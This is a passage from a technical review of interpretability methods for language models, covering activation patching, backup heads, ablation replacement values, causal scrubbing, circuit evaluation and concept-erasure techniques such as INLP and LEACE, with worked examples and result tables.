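This makes faithfulness and completeness scores hard to interpret. By the ratio defined earlier, the circuit's faithfulness is (3.68 − 1.44)/3.68 = 0.61. Its completeness score, which should be 0 if nothing is missing, is (3.68 − 4.75)/3.68 = −0.29. The two scores add up to 0.32. Without an interaction between the groups, they would add up to 1, and a researcher could infer one from the other.

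The completeness score is negative because the remaining heads respond to a state in which the circuit's output belongs to a different sentence, and their response adds damage. A negative score doesn't mean that the circuit is more than complete. Chen and colleagues count a larger change after removing the circuit as better completeness, but applied to the logit difference, that rule would rate these 26 heads as more complete than the set of all 144, which contains them.

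Adding up individual scores can also underestimate a group's effect. In the greater-than task, ablating the second MLP layer of GPT-2 small lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating the third lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107, more than the sum of 0.891. An earlier account had placed the early MLP layers mostly in a chain, without testing them in groups.

### The apparent conflict over backup heads

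Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measured how much each of the eight documented backup heads matters before and after corrupting the name movers. The first four rows show the backups that most resemble name movers.

| Backup | Noising effect, name movers intact | Noising effect, name movers corrupted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | 0.113 | 0.098 | −0.015 |
| 10.1 | 0.110 | 0.127 | +0.017 |
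| 9.0 | −0.024 | −0.015 | +0.009 |
| 10.6 | 0.177 | 0.274 | +0.097 |
| 9.7 | 0.336 | 0.364 | +0.028 |
| 11.9 | 0.045 | 0.111 | +0.066 |
| 10.2 | 0.052 | 0.312 | +0.260 |
| 11.2 | −0.359 | 0.237 | +0.596 |

Three of the four name-mover-like backups barely changed. This seems to contradict Gong and colleagues, whose conditional co-ablation identified the documented backups by their growing effect, with an AUC of 0.941. Even if these three heads (10.10, 10.1 and 9.0) caused every ranking error, an AUC that high means they would still rank above 84% of the non-backup heads on average.

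The studies show growth in the group as a whole but differ on which heads account for it. The changes in the table add up to 1.06. In Gong and colleagues' experiments, the eight backups' individual effects on the logit difference rose from a total of about 0.37 to 0.82.

The co-ablation ranking held up with mean and resampled values, so different replacement values probably don't explain why the rankings differ. But this check isn't conclusive, because Gong and colleagues drew the resampled values from any token position in other sentences with a repeated name, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues used matching sentences with three unrelated names.

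The choice of measure is a more likely explanation. The co-ablation score measures changes to the model's whole output distribution, and for every documented backup head, less than 1% of the measured effect lies along the difference between the two names. A head's score can therefore rise without the head becoming more important for choosing Mary over John.

Wang and colleagues originally identified the backups by another measure, their direct effect on the logits, while both later studies let subsequent heads respond. The choice of measure makes a large difference even within one experiment. After Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, the backups' direct contributions grew by 1.11, but the effects of ablating them one at a time grew by only about 0.45 in total. Heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 could be writing more in favor of Mary while later heads or normalization offset the increase.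 Scoring these three heads by all three measures, on the same sentences and with the same replacement values, would show whether this is happening.

The largest change came from head 10.7, which isn't a backup. Corrupting this head raises the logit difference by 1.25 when the name movers are intact, but lowers it by 0.27 when they are corrupted. This change of 1.52 is larger than the eight backups' changes combined. It fits the dose experiments, in which head 10.7 also responded most strongly to the name movers.

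### Compiled models may flatter the methods

Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on models whose circuits they already know, such as those made by Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights. Tracr stores each program variable in its own set of directions in the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Patching a component can therefore produce an interaction only if a later operation combines the component's output with something else that differs between the prompts, for example by comparing two counts.

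Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 compiled programs from InterpBench, a benchmark for interpretability methods. In 99 of them, every interaction was smaller than 0.00001. In the other 30, the interaction was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output.

When the interaction is zero, noising and denoising give identical scores. A test on these models therefore can't show whether a method would miss the name movers when patching in one direction or the induction heads when patching in the other. A good result shows that a method can recover a circuit in the easy case, where the effects of its parts are mostly additive.

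### Reporting the interaction and what it costs

Some researchers already patch in both directions. *reward-lens* supports both but calls denoising "the symmetric choice", which is misleading if it implies that the two are interchangeable. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) ranks components by the average of the two scores, which equals PIE + INT/2 when both use the same scale. This average would be 1.43 for head 9.9 and 0.55 for head 5.5, so both would rank highly, but it would not show that they matter in opposite circumstances. The paper does report the gap between the two scores, and describes its top attention layers as more necessary than sufficient. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) patches whole sets of heads in both directions, which includes the interactions within each set but doesn't measure them separately.

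Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend treating the interaction as a result in its own right. A large value means that a head's score depends on the prompt supplying the background, and that a ranking of single heads may miss parts of the mechanism. A value near zero means that both directions give the head similar scores on those prompts, but it doesn't guarantee that the head's score will predict the effect of removing several heads together.

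Patching single heads in both directions takes only modestly more computation. GPT-2 small needs 288 patched runs per pair of prompts instead of 144, plus one ordinary run on each prompt. Measuring every pair of heads takes another 10,296 runs, and there are about 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets of heads. Conditional co-ablation avoids most of these runs when a researcher already knows which heads to remove. It needed 283 runs for the three name movers, while a version that added up only pairwise interactions needed 567 and ranked the backup heads slightly less well, with an AUC of 0.927. Vaidyanathan and colleagues say that only a full search over combinations is guaranteed to account for every interaction, and such a search is infeasible for current models.

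The numbers are also harder to interpret in a less familiar circuit. The signs made sense in GPT-2 small because Wang and colleagues had already sorted the heads by role. If each head has several roles, its interaction would mix several relationships, and the same sign could again have very different causes.

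## Published circuits scored under different replacement values

Wang and colleagues reported that their 26-head circuit recovers 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference on the Mary-and-John task. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, later scored the same heads with a baseline subtracted. They got 96% when they replaced the other heads' outputs with averages over other sentences, but 64% when they used outputs from a single other sentence. A circuit's score therefore depends on what replaces the rest of the network, and researchers disagree about what the replacement should be.

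### The case for resampling

*Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, makes the best-known argument against zero and mean ablation. Its premise is that when researchers leave a component out of an explanation, they mean that the behavior may depend on the component's usual range of values, but not on which input produced the current one. They rarely mean that the network makes no use of the component's output at all, since replacing that output with enormous numbers would wreck almost any model. Resampling tests the intended claim directly, because it keeps the usual range of values but breaks the connection to the current input.

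An appendix to *Causal scrubbing* gives three objections to the alternatives. The first is that replacing activations with zero or the mean takes the network off distribution in an arbitrary way. For example, the head described earlier writes +1 or −1 but never its mean of 0.

Setting a component to its mean also has an unpredictable effect on measured performance. For example, a model that predicts a number might have a component that doesn't matter for the task, but setting that component to its mean raises every prediction by 1. The component then looks useful on inputs where the model guesses 2 too high, because the error grows to 3, and harmful on inputs where it guesses 2 too low, because the error shrinks to 1.

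The third objection is that both methods remove variation the model may rely on. Suppose a model trained with dropout normally uses modules M1 and M2, but switches to M3 when M2 outputs zero. Zeroing M2 activates M3, so M2 seems to do nothing. Resampling M2 makes its output wrong but not zero, so M3 stays inactive and performance drops.

The last example works only if the backup responds to missing output and not to incorrect output. In real models, resampling doesn't reliably prevent compensation. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair with resampled values, as did Rushing and Nanda.

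### Causal scrubbing as a procedure

Causal scrubbing extends resampling from single components to whole explanations. The researcher writes the explanation as a small diagram of calculations and matches each calculation to a part of the network. The researcher then swaps activations between inputs wherever the diagram implies those inputs are interchangeable, and measures how much of the behavior remains.

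Redwood Research illustrates this with a network that reads three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B checks whether the second is, and part D outputs "true" if either check succeeds. It also holds that part C and the third number don't affect the output.

For the input (5, 6, 7), D should be true. Working backward from the output, the algorithm first picks another input for which D is true, say (1, 9, 2). A's check fails on this input and B's succeeds, so the algorithm computes A from an input whose first number is 3 or less, and B from a different input whose second number is above 3. It takes C's activation from any input. Within A, only the first number has to come from the chosen input, and the other two can come from a random one. D then combines activations from several unrelated inputs, but it should still output "true" if the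 hypothesis is right.

Redwood Research scores the result as

% loss recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_model)

where L is the average loss, a measure of prediction error, and L_shuffled is the loss when each output is compared with the label of a random other input. If the three losses are 5 when shuffled, 2 when scrubbed and 1 for the intact model, the hypothesis recovers 75%. The score can exceed 100% or fall below zero, and the appendix treats it as an aid for comparing hypotheses, not as a true fraction.

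The method tests only whether the inputs a hypothesis treats as interchangeable are in fact interchangeable, and Redwood Research acknowledges that some wrong hypotheses will pass. It also favors vague hypotheses. If a researcher claims that every detail of the input matters everywhere, no swaps are allowed and the score is 100%. A high score therefore means more when the hypothesis permits many swaps.

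### Rescoring the indirect-object circuit

Miller and colleagues list six choices researchers make in an ablation experiment: how finely to divide the network, whether to ablate components or connections, what value to insert, which token positions to change, whether to destroy a clean signal or restore it, and whether to act on the circuit or on everything else. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

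They then varied some of these choices for the indirect-object circuit. Wang and colleagues had described it as a set of connections between heads but tested it by ablating heads. In that test, a retained head still receives the output of every earlier retained head, even through connections the published diagram leaves out. Ablating connections removes those extra inputs.

This change raised the scores substantially. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections and also kept to the token positions in the published description, the median score was well over 100%. In this test, which best matches the description, the isolated circuit typically gives the right name a larger margin than the full model does. The extra connections must, on balance, have lowered the score.

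Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically clear only for head ablations. Ablating at every token position also lowered the scores, while averaging over more reference sentences raised them. Scores also depended on whether the repeated name came first and third among the three names in a sentence, or second and third.

The score also depended on whether the logit differences were averaged before or after taking the percentage. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 2. The ratio of the averages is 122%, but the average of the two ratios, 75% and 2,000%, is about 1,040%. On the real prompts, some individual scores reached tens of thousands of percent, and the middle half of the scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points. A circuit can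 therefore average near 100% while scoring far above that on some sentences and far below it on others.

Two other circuits were just as sensitive to the replacement value. One, an eight-head circuit in a four-layer model, fills in the next argument name in a Python function's documentation, or docstring. On prompts that the full model gets right, Zhang and colleagues found that the circuit gave the same answer 77.1% of the time under mean ablation and 47.2% under resampling.

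The other circuit recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball, in Pythia-2.8B. Miller and colleagues found that its accuracy fell to zero under resampling. Mean-ablating the whole model gives about 33%, the same as guessing among the three sports. Their resampled activations came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, so they pushed the model toward a particular wrong answer every time. The zero accuracy depends on this pairing, because if the replacement athletes were drawn at random from three equally common sports, a third of them would play the right one. Miller and colleagues add that the result doesn't refute the original study, which aimed to find where the model recalls the fact, not to isolate a complete circuit.

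### Does the ablation define the task?

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts doesn't determine which circuit is best, because "the ablation partly determines the task". Their clearest evidence comes from a tiny transformer that was compiled by Tracr, which means its correct circuit should be known exactly. At each position, the transformer outputs the proportion of characters so far that are x. One connection, from the input to an attention head, supplies only the position of each character. Positions are the same in every input, so resampling leaves this information intact and the connection seems unnecessary. The connection becomes essential under zero ablation, which destroys the information.

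An earlier benchmark used the zero-ablation circuit as the right answer when testing three search methods based on resampling, and all three seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues instead used the resampling circuit as the right answer and had every method ablate connections, all three recovered that circuit perfectly.

They draw a similar distinction for the Mary-and-John task. They recommend zero ablation for researchers who want to include the mechanism that decides a name should come next, and mean ablation for those who want to know how the model chooses the name, given that a name is due.

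In an online discussion of the paper, one reader replied that this second recommendation is incomplete unless it specifies a reference distribution. Averaging over general web text would also remove the expectation of a name, so the choice of which sentences to average over matters more here than the choice between the mean and zero.

Another reader asked whether mean ablation is ever more than a way to approximate resampling with less compute. The reply was that resampling biases the model toward a specific corrupted output, as it did with the sports. Averaging the results of many resamples doesn't remove this difference. Let f(x, y) be the result when the circuit sees input x and all other activations are replaced with y, their values on another input. Mean ablation computes f(x, E[y]), while repeated resampling estimates E[f(x, y)]. These are equal if f is linear in y, but accuracy is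 not linear in y. For example, inserting the signal for either of two wrong sports makes the model wrong, while inserting the average of the two signals can leave it undecided.

Researchers can also use the slogan to excuse differences it doesn't explain. A change of task explains why the position connection appears under one ablation and not the other, but not why a circuit's score should depend on the number of reference sentences, which affects how precisely the researcher estimates the mean.

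### Noise or another token

Some experiments corrupt the prompt and let the effects spread through the network. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways of doing this. One method added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the important tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. The other replaced those tokens with different ones. For factual recall, they built 145 pairs of matching prompts and used each prompt in turn as the clean one. On the Mary-and-John task, they usually added the noise to the second mention of the repeated name.

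Replacing a token gives an ordinary sentence with its own right answer, which can serve as the original prompt's wrong answer in the logit difference. A noisy prompt has no such answer, so Zhang and Nanda used the one from the matching replacement prompt. Redwood Research points out that noise may also have no effect where activations are much larger than the noise, as massive activations would be.

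Li and Janson note that token replacement usually requires two prompts that match token by token, and that such pairs may be difficult or impossible to write for broad behaviors. Token replacement also deletes only part of the information in an activation, because the replacement still carries everything the two prompts share.

### The best constant

Li and Janson's optimal ablation, introduced earlier, replaces reference sentences and matched pairs with an optimization. They ask what the best performance is that the model could have achieved without component A. Writing f(X; A ← a) for the model's output with A set to a, the answer uses

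a* = argminₐ E[L(f(X; A ← a), f(X))]

L measures how far the ablated model's predictions are from the intact model's. No formula gives a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

They offer this as the canonical choice because every replacement that ignores the input deletes the same information. If one such replacement does worse than another, the excess loss must therefore come from spoofing. The constant a* does at least as well as any random replacement because the expected loss of a random replacement is an average of the losses from different constants, and an average can't be lower than its lowest member.

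For the median attention head or MLP layer in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of that under zero ablation, 18% of that under resampling and 33% of that under mean ablation. Optimal ablation's ranking of the components was also the closest to the ranking produced by patching from a matched sentence with unrelated names. Its rank correlation was 0.91, compared with about 0.83 for mean ablation and resampling and 0.59 for zero ablation.

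Optimal ablation also changes how a published circuit compares with alternatives. Under the other methods, automated searches found circuits with fewer connections and 84% to 85% less loss than the published indirect-object circuit. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had 29% less loss. Li and Janson take this as a sign that spoofing by the parts outside the published circuit had raised its loss under the other methods.

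These scores don't always measure what a researcher wants to know. A component that writes the same essential vector on every input gets an importance of zero, because a constant can replace it perfectly.

### Can a fitted constant create behavior?

A constant replacement value carries no information about the input, but it can change how the retained components process it. For example, let x be 1 or −1, and let the correct output be x. A main path writes x. A side unit writes max(0, x + g), where g comes from a third component that always writes −1, so the side unit writes 0 on every ordinary input. Suppose we test the side unit alone as a circuit.

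| Run | Main path | g | Side unit (x = 1, x = −1) | Output (x = 1, x = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | x | −1 | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |
| Rest of the network at its mean | 0 | −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Rest of the network at fitted constants | −1 | +1 | 2, 0 | 1, −1 |

With fitted constants, the side unit is a perfect circuit, because the constants activate a pathway that the intact network never uses. This correctly answers Li and Janson's question, since the network could do the task without its main path. But a researcher would be wrong to take the result as evidence about how the intact network does the task.

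Li and Janson's experiment on GPT-2 XL calls for the same caution. They corrupted the subject of a factual prompt and measured how much of the right answer's lost probability returned when they restored a few layers. The best group of five attention layers at the last token restored 20.2% when the corruption was Gaussian noise, and the best group restored 42.6% when it was a fitted constant. But they fitted a separate constant for each group to make restoring that group work best, which favors high scores. The low scores are more convincing because the fitting favored those groups too. Groups centered on layers 15 to 23 restored only 1.7% on average, compared with 7.0% under noise.

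Zhang and colleagues tested the published indirect-object circuit and circuits found by three automated search methods, and their scores are somewhat reassuring. Of the three methods, ACDC removes connections one at a time, EAP-IG ranks them by a gradient-based estimate of their effect, and Edge Pruning learns which to keep.

| Circuit | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
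| ACDC, 402 connections | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Edge Pruning, 256 to 268 connections | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

The fitted constants produced no scores above 1, while mean ablation produced two. However, the constants are fitted to match the full model, so they would produce a score near 1 whether or not they opened a new pathway. A better test would compare the retained heads' activations in the circuit with their activations in the full model.

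The circuits' ranking also changes with the replacement value. The Edge Pruning circuit's score is the furthest from 1 under mean ablation and the closest to 1 under resampling. This is partly because Zhang and colleagues used resampled scores to choose the sizes of the Edge Pruning and EAP-IG circuits.

### S2 hacking

Mean ablation can also make a circuit outperform the model it is supposed to explain. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan et al., 2024) adds "Mary was happy" to the usual prompt, just before John gives the drink. Both names now occur twice, so a procedure that discards repeated names has no name left to output. In a third version, Mary occurs three times and John twice. If the circuit suppressed the most repeated name, it should answer "John".

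| Prompt | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Mary twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Mary three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The full model's output became less certain as Mary's name recurred, but the circuit's output hardly changed. Nainani and colleagues traced the difference to the token position S2, where the subject, John, is mentioned for the second time. In the published circuit, this is the only position from which the heads that detect repetition can send a signal to the end of the sentence. The ablation cuts off the same signal from every other position, including Mary's second mention, so the information that Mary's name is repeated never reaches the end of the sentence.

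Head 8.6, one of the heads that steer the name movers away from John, shows this effect. It divides its attention between the second Mary and the second John in the full model, but attends mainly to John in the isolated circuit. The researchers' choice of which positions to leave intact effectively supplied the name to reject.

The experiment creates the shortcut, although the name "S2 hacking" suggests a trick by the circuit. Resampling from sentences with three unrelated names would probably create it too, since those sentences also contain no signal that Mary is a repeat. The original prompts could not have revealed the shortcut because John is the only repeated name in them, so a circuit that can only pick out John behaves much like one that picks out whichever name is repeated.

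When Nainani and colleagues searched for circuits on the new prompts, they found the same heads with extra connections from the added words. The heads therefore seem to generalize, but the published set of connections doesn't.

A score above 100% can have more ordinary causes, such as the removal of components that oppose the right answer, as the negative name movers do. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which studies how models adapt to low-resource languages, reports a related case in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. A comparison set of "near-zero" heads preserved accuracy very well in several languages when every other head was zeroed. Yet removing that set from the intact model did much less damage than removing the proposed circuit. The paper attributes this to redundancy or to the removal of heads that interfere.

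### Circuits that leave out the model's mistakes

If ablation tends to remove what causes a model's errors, circuits should reproduce its correct answers more often than its errors. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 100,000 Mary-and-John sentences, of which GPT-2 small got 884 wrong. Under mean ablation, the four kinds of circuit matched the model's answer on 97.3% to 99.5% of the sentences it got right. The next table shows how many of its errors they reproduced.

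| Circuit | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 15.2% | 40.6% | 10.0% |
| ACDC | 11.8% | 24.8% | 8.1% |
| EAP-IG | 41.7% | 51.4% | 44.0% |
| Edge Pruning | 11.4% | 17.6% | 15.2% |

Errors are so rare here that missing most of them barely affects an average score. Resampling does better, but partly because it makes the circuits less accurate overall. The published circuit also answered wrongly on 8.8% of the sentences that the model gets right.

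The missing errors are partly systematic. Zhang and colleagues extended the published circuit by restoring selected heads at 63 more positions. On new sentences, this raised the share of errors reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Biasing the circuit's output toward the repeated name until it lost the same amount of agreement reproduced 20.4% of the errors.

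Some of the restored heads carry information about the object being given. Replacing that information with the information for "snack" brought back the right name for 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. The object affects which name the model chooses, although the published account of the task gives it no role.

Not every circuit shows this gap. Under mean ablation, one docstring circuit reproduced 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its correct answers. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers about which the model was equally unsure, the gap shrank in several multiple-choice science tests but persisted in every indirect-object test.

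### Many circuits for one behavior

A good score also doesn't show that a circuit is the only one that would have passed. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) used two automated methods to find circuits for six tasks in five models. It measured overlap as the fraction of components in either circuit that were in both. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, while circuits that one of the methods found for different tasks overlapped by 0.56, so the choice of method affected the result more than the choice of task did.

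Many of the shared components were large MLP layers that serve every task. With that method, zeroing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing the circuits for other tasks. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions, so the replacement value does not explain these results.

Circuits with different structures can implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that only requires copying a sequence of tokens. They varied how common the tokens were in the training data and repeated each search three times. The circuits differed in structure, but connections found with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model but the smallest, a core shared by most of the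 circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. The researchers also trained small transformers to follow two distinct rules, to check that their tests could detect a real difference, and the tests distinguished between the two.

They also compared two ways of scoring. One keeps only the connections in the circuit. The other keeps every outgoing connection from any component that has at least one in the circuit, and it raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Keeping extra connections had lowered the score in Miller and colleagues' tests of the indirect-object circuit, so neither method is always more lenient.

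*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) applied statistical tests to six published circuits. Shi and colleagues could remove 20% of the connections from two of them with little effect on how well each circuit approximated the model.

Exhaustive checks are possible only for very small circuits. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) produced such circuits by training models to perform a behavior through fewer connections. Of 19 circuits small enough to test every subset, 11 had no removable connections. In the worst of the others, 3 of the 12 connections were enough. These results apply to the retrained models, and Senthil Kumar notes that the number of connections depends on replacing removed signals with those from a corrupted prompt.

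Researchers haven't settled on one replacement value. In 2026, Arora and colleagues used the mean, Li and Subramani mainly used zero, and Senthil Kumar used corrupted prompts. Some researchers now report results for several values. Gong and colleagues' conditional ranking of backup heads, described earlier, hardly changed with the replacement value. But when they ablated one head at a time in the intact model, the AUC ranged from 0.603 with zero to 0.753 with the mean.

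*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* tests fixed sets of heads under eight replacement rules. The heads help Pythia-410M respond to how often two symbols occur in a prompt, and the paper's target was to remove 85% of this response. Under the least favorable rule, the sets removed between 52% and 81%, depending on the order of the symbols. The heads influence the response under all eight rules, but whether they meet the target depends on the rule.

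## Projecting out a concept: what erasing a direction does and does not show

Circuit tests replace whole components or connections, but a concept such as grammatical number may have no component of its own. Many heads and MLP layers can each write a little of it into the residual stream, where it appears as a direction. To find out whether a language model uses number when it chooses between "is" and "are", researchers try to erase that direction and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. They usually check the erasure with a linear probe, a classifier that predicts the concept from a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. If a newly trained probe does no better than guessing, a linear classifier can no longer recover number from the activation, but the network may still be using it in some other form.

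### Two ways to erase a direction

Shauli Ravfogel and coauthors introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) in *Null It Out* (2020). The method trains a probe, projects out the direction that the probe uses, and repeats until a new probe does no better than guessing. If the probe's weights are w, each round applies

h ← h − (w·h)w / ‖w‖²

For a concept with several classes, such as part of speech, the probe has a weight matrix W with one row per class. The projection step becomes h ← (I − W⁺W)h, where W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W. The result lies in the nullspace of W, the set of vectors that W maps to zero.

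One round of projection is often not enough to remove a concept. Suppose activations have two coordinates, with singular nouns averaging (4, 1) and plural nouns (6, 2). Suppose also that the best probe uses only the first coordinate. After the first projection, the averages are (0, 1) and (0, 2), so a new probe can use the second coordinate. A second projection sends every noun to (0, 0), which erases grammatical number along with everything else in the activations.

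LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), a 2023 method by Nora Belrose and coauthors, instead looks for the smallest change that removes the concept. Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, state the problem as finding the matrix P that minimizes

E‖Ph − h‖² subject to Cov(Ph, c) = 0

where c is the concept label written as numbers. The solution is

P = I − M⁻¹(MΣ)(MΣ)⁺M, with M = Cov(h)^(−1/2) and Σ = Cov(h, c)

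and the erasure is h ← μ + P(h − μ), where μ is the average activation. M rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. The formula removes the directions that vary with the concept and then undoes the rescaling. After that, no linear classifier can beat one that ignores the activation.

With two classes, the formula simplifies. Let δ be the difference between the class averages and v = Cov(h)⁻¹δ the direction that best separates the classes. Then

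h ← h − [v·(h − μ) / (v·δ)] δ

LEACE measures grammatical number along v but moves the activation along δ. In the example, v points along the first coordinate, δ is (2, 1), and μ is (5, 1.5) if the classes are equally common. Both class averages move to (5, 1.5). A singular noun at (4, 1.2) moves to (5, 1.7), so it stays 0.2 above its class average on the second coordinate, a difference INLP would have erased.

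### Projecting to zero and projecting to the mean

INLP sets the erased coordinate to zero, while LEACE sets it to its average. For one direction u of length 1, projecting to the mean is

h ← h − (u·(h − μ))u

which differs from projecting to zero by (u·μ)u, the same vector for every input. If the coordinate is 4 for singular nouns and 6 for plural ones, all nouns end up at 0 after the zero edit and at 5 after the mean edit. Neither value reveals a noun's number.

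A probe trained after the edit can absorb this constant difference into its offset, so it performs equally well on both versions. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, remove gender from text embeddings by projection, without a mean correction. This is reasonable for their purpose because they train new classifiers on the projected embeddings.

A frozen network can't adjust in this way. Suppose a later neuron computes max(0, u·h − 3), which is 1 for singular nouns and 3 for plural ones. The mean edit gives 2, between the two, and the zero edit gives 0. Another neuron computes max(0, 2 − u·h), which is 0 for every ordinary noun but 2 after the zero edit. Any change in the output after the zero edit may therefore come from this second neuron rather than from the loss of information about grammatical number.

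The mean is safer here, but as with mean ablation, it may be a value that the network never produces.

### Amnesic probing and its random-direction control

In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Yanai Elazar and coauthors used erasure to test which properties a model uses. They used INLP to remove properties such as part of speech from BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, and measured how much worse its predictions became. The properties a probe could read most accurately were not reliably the ones whose removal hurt predictions most, so a model can evidently carry information that its predictions hardly depend on.

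Removing many directions harms a model no matter what they represent, so the experiment needs a control. Elazar and coauthors removed the same number of random directions and compared the damage. Suppose the intact model is right 90% of the time, erasing part of speech lowers this to 60%, and erasing random directions lowers it to 85%. Then only 25 of the 30 lost points might be due to the loss of part of speech in particular.

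This control matches the number of directions removed but not the size of the change. A random direction in a 768-dimensional space carries, on average, 1/768 of an activation's squared length. The directions found by a probe are likely to be ones along which classes differ widely, and these may carry much more. The control for massive activations had the same weakness. Researchers can instead choose random directions whose removal moves the activation about as far as removing the probe's directions does, if such directions exist.

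Erasing random directions also doesn't control for the loss of information correlated with the concept. Nouns and verbs differ in how common they are and where they tend to occur in a sentence, so erasing part of speech may remove some information about word frequency and position too. Fan and colleagues point out that LEACE can likewise distort the remaining content when it is correlated with the concept.

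### What a linear probe can miss

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, define what a failed probe establishes. For a family V of classifiers, let H(Z) be the lowest average prediction loss for a concept Z without access to the activation, and H(Z | h) the lowest loss with access to it. The activation is guarded against Z if

H(Z) − H(Z | h) < ε

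for some small ε. Log-linear guardedness is the case in which V contains the models that compute weighted sums and convert them into probabilities. The definition covers only that family. If the activation contained no information about Z at all, no later computation could recover it, but guardedness is a weaker condition.

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that if an activation is guarded, a linear classifier's yes-or-no answer based on it is also guarded, under the simplifying assumption that each probability can take only two values. This holds because reading Z from that answer would also be a linear way of reading Z from the activation.

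With more than two possible answers, the guarantee fails. Suppose singular nouns are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and plural nouns are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with all four points equally common. Both classes average (0, 0), so LEACE has nothing to remove, and no straight line separates them. A classifier with four answers could have the weights (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1). At the point (1, 1), its scores are 2, 0, −2 and 0, so it picks the first answer. Each score is linear, but picking the largest is a nonlinear step, and it gives each of the four points a different answer. The answer therefore reveals whether the noun is singular or plural.

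The four-answer example applies to a language model's last layer, because that layer chooses among thousands of tokens. This contradicts earlier work, which argued that the layer couldn't recover an erased concept because it is linear. Earlier layers have even more ways to recover the concept. In the example, |h₁ + h₂| − |h₁ − h₂| is 2 for singular nouns and −2 for plural ones, and an MLP layer can compute this with four ordinary neurons. These constructions show that a network could still use the concept, but not that trained networks do.

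Saillenfest and Lemberger tried to block nonlinear classifiers as well. On BERT embeddings of short biographies, a nonlinear classifier identified gender with 99.4% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for guessing. They reduced the classifier's accuracy to 54.1%, but they had to discard all but 50 of the 768 dimensions, and accuracy at predicting occupation fell from 80.0% to 54.1%. Some of that loss may be unavoidable, because gender and occupation are correlated in the data. But erasing this much could change a model's behavior for many reasons unrelated to gender.

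### Image classifiers after the cue is gone

In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) compared readability with reliance in image classifiers. One of their datasets shows land birds and water birds against backgrounds that match the type of bird in 95% of training images, so a classifier can learn to use the background as a shortcut. The other pairs urban and country cars with matching backgrounds and objects.

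Their main experiment swaps activations between images and doesn't project anything out. For each bird image, they made a partner with the same bird on the opposite background. Then, one layer at a time, they replaced the activations at the background's location with the partner's. In early layers, this reproduced most of the effect of changing the background in the image itself. In 86% to 93% of image pairs, the swap's effect eventually fell to a fifth or less and stayed there for at least three layers. This typically began 57% to 66% of the way through the network. By then, information from the background had spread to other locations, so an erasure confined to the original location would miss it.

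Wang and Lu then compared several edits, each made at a single layer. The table shows results averaged over both datasets and two kinds of network. The remaining distance measures how far the edited prediction is from the prediction for the partner image. It is 1 with no edit and 0 if the two predictions match. All edits apply only at the cue's location, except the one marked "everywhere".

| Edit | Accuracy of a linear probe for the cue | Remaining distance |
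|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% | 1.00 |
| Set to zero | 75.8% | 0.47 |
| Set to mean | 69.3% | 0.38 |
| INLP | 51.8% | 0.31 |
| LEACE | 50.9% | 0.28 |
| LEACE everywhere | 50.4% | 0.27 |
| Activations from the partner image | 55.2% | 0.19 |

Guessing gives 50%, so LEACE makes the cue almost unreadable to a linear probe. Yet the predictions still differ from those for the partner image. Inserting the partner's activations leaves the cue slightly more readable than LEACE does, but brings the predictions closer to the partner's. Wang and Lu conclude that the cue can keep influencing the prediction even when a linear probe can no longer read it.

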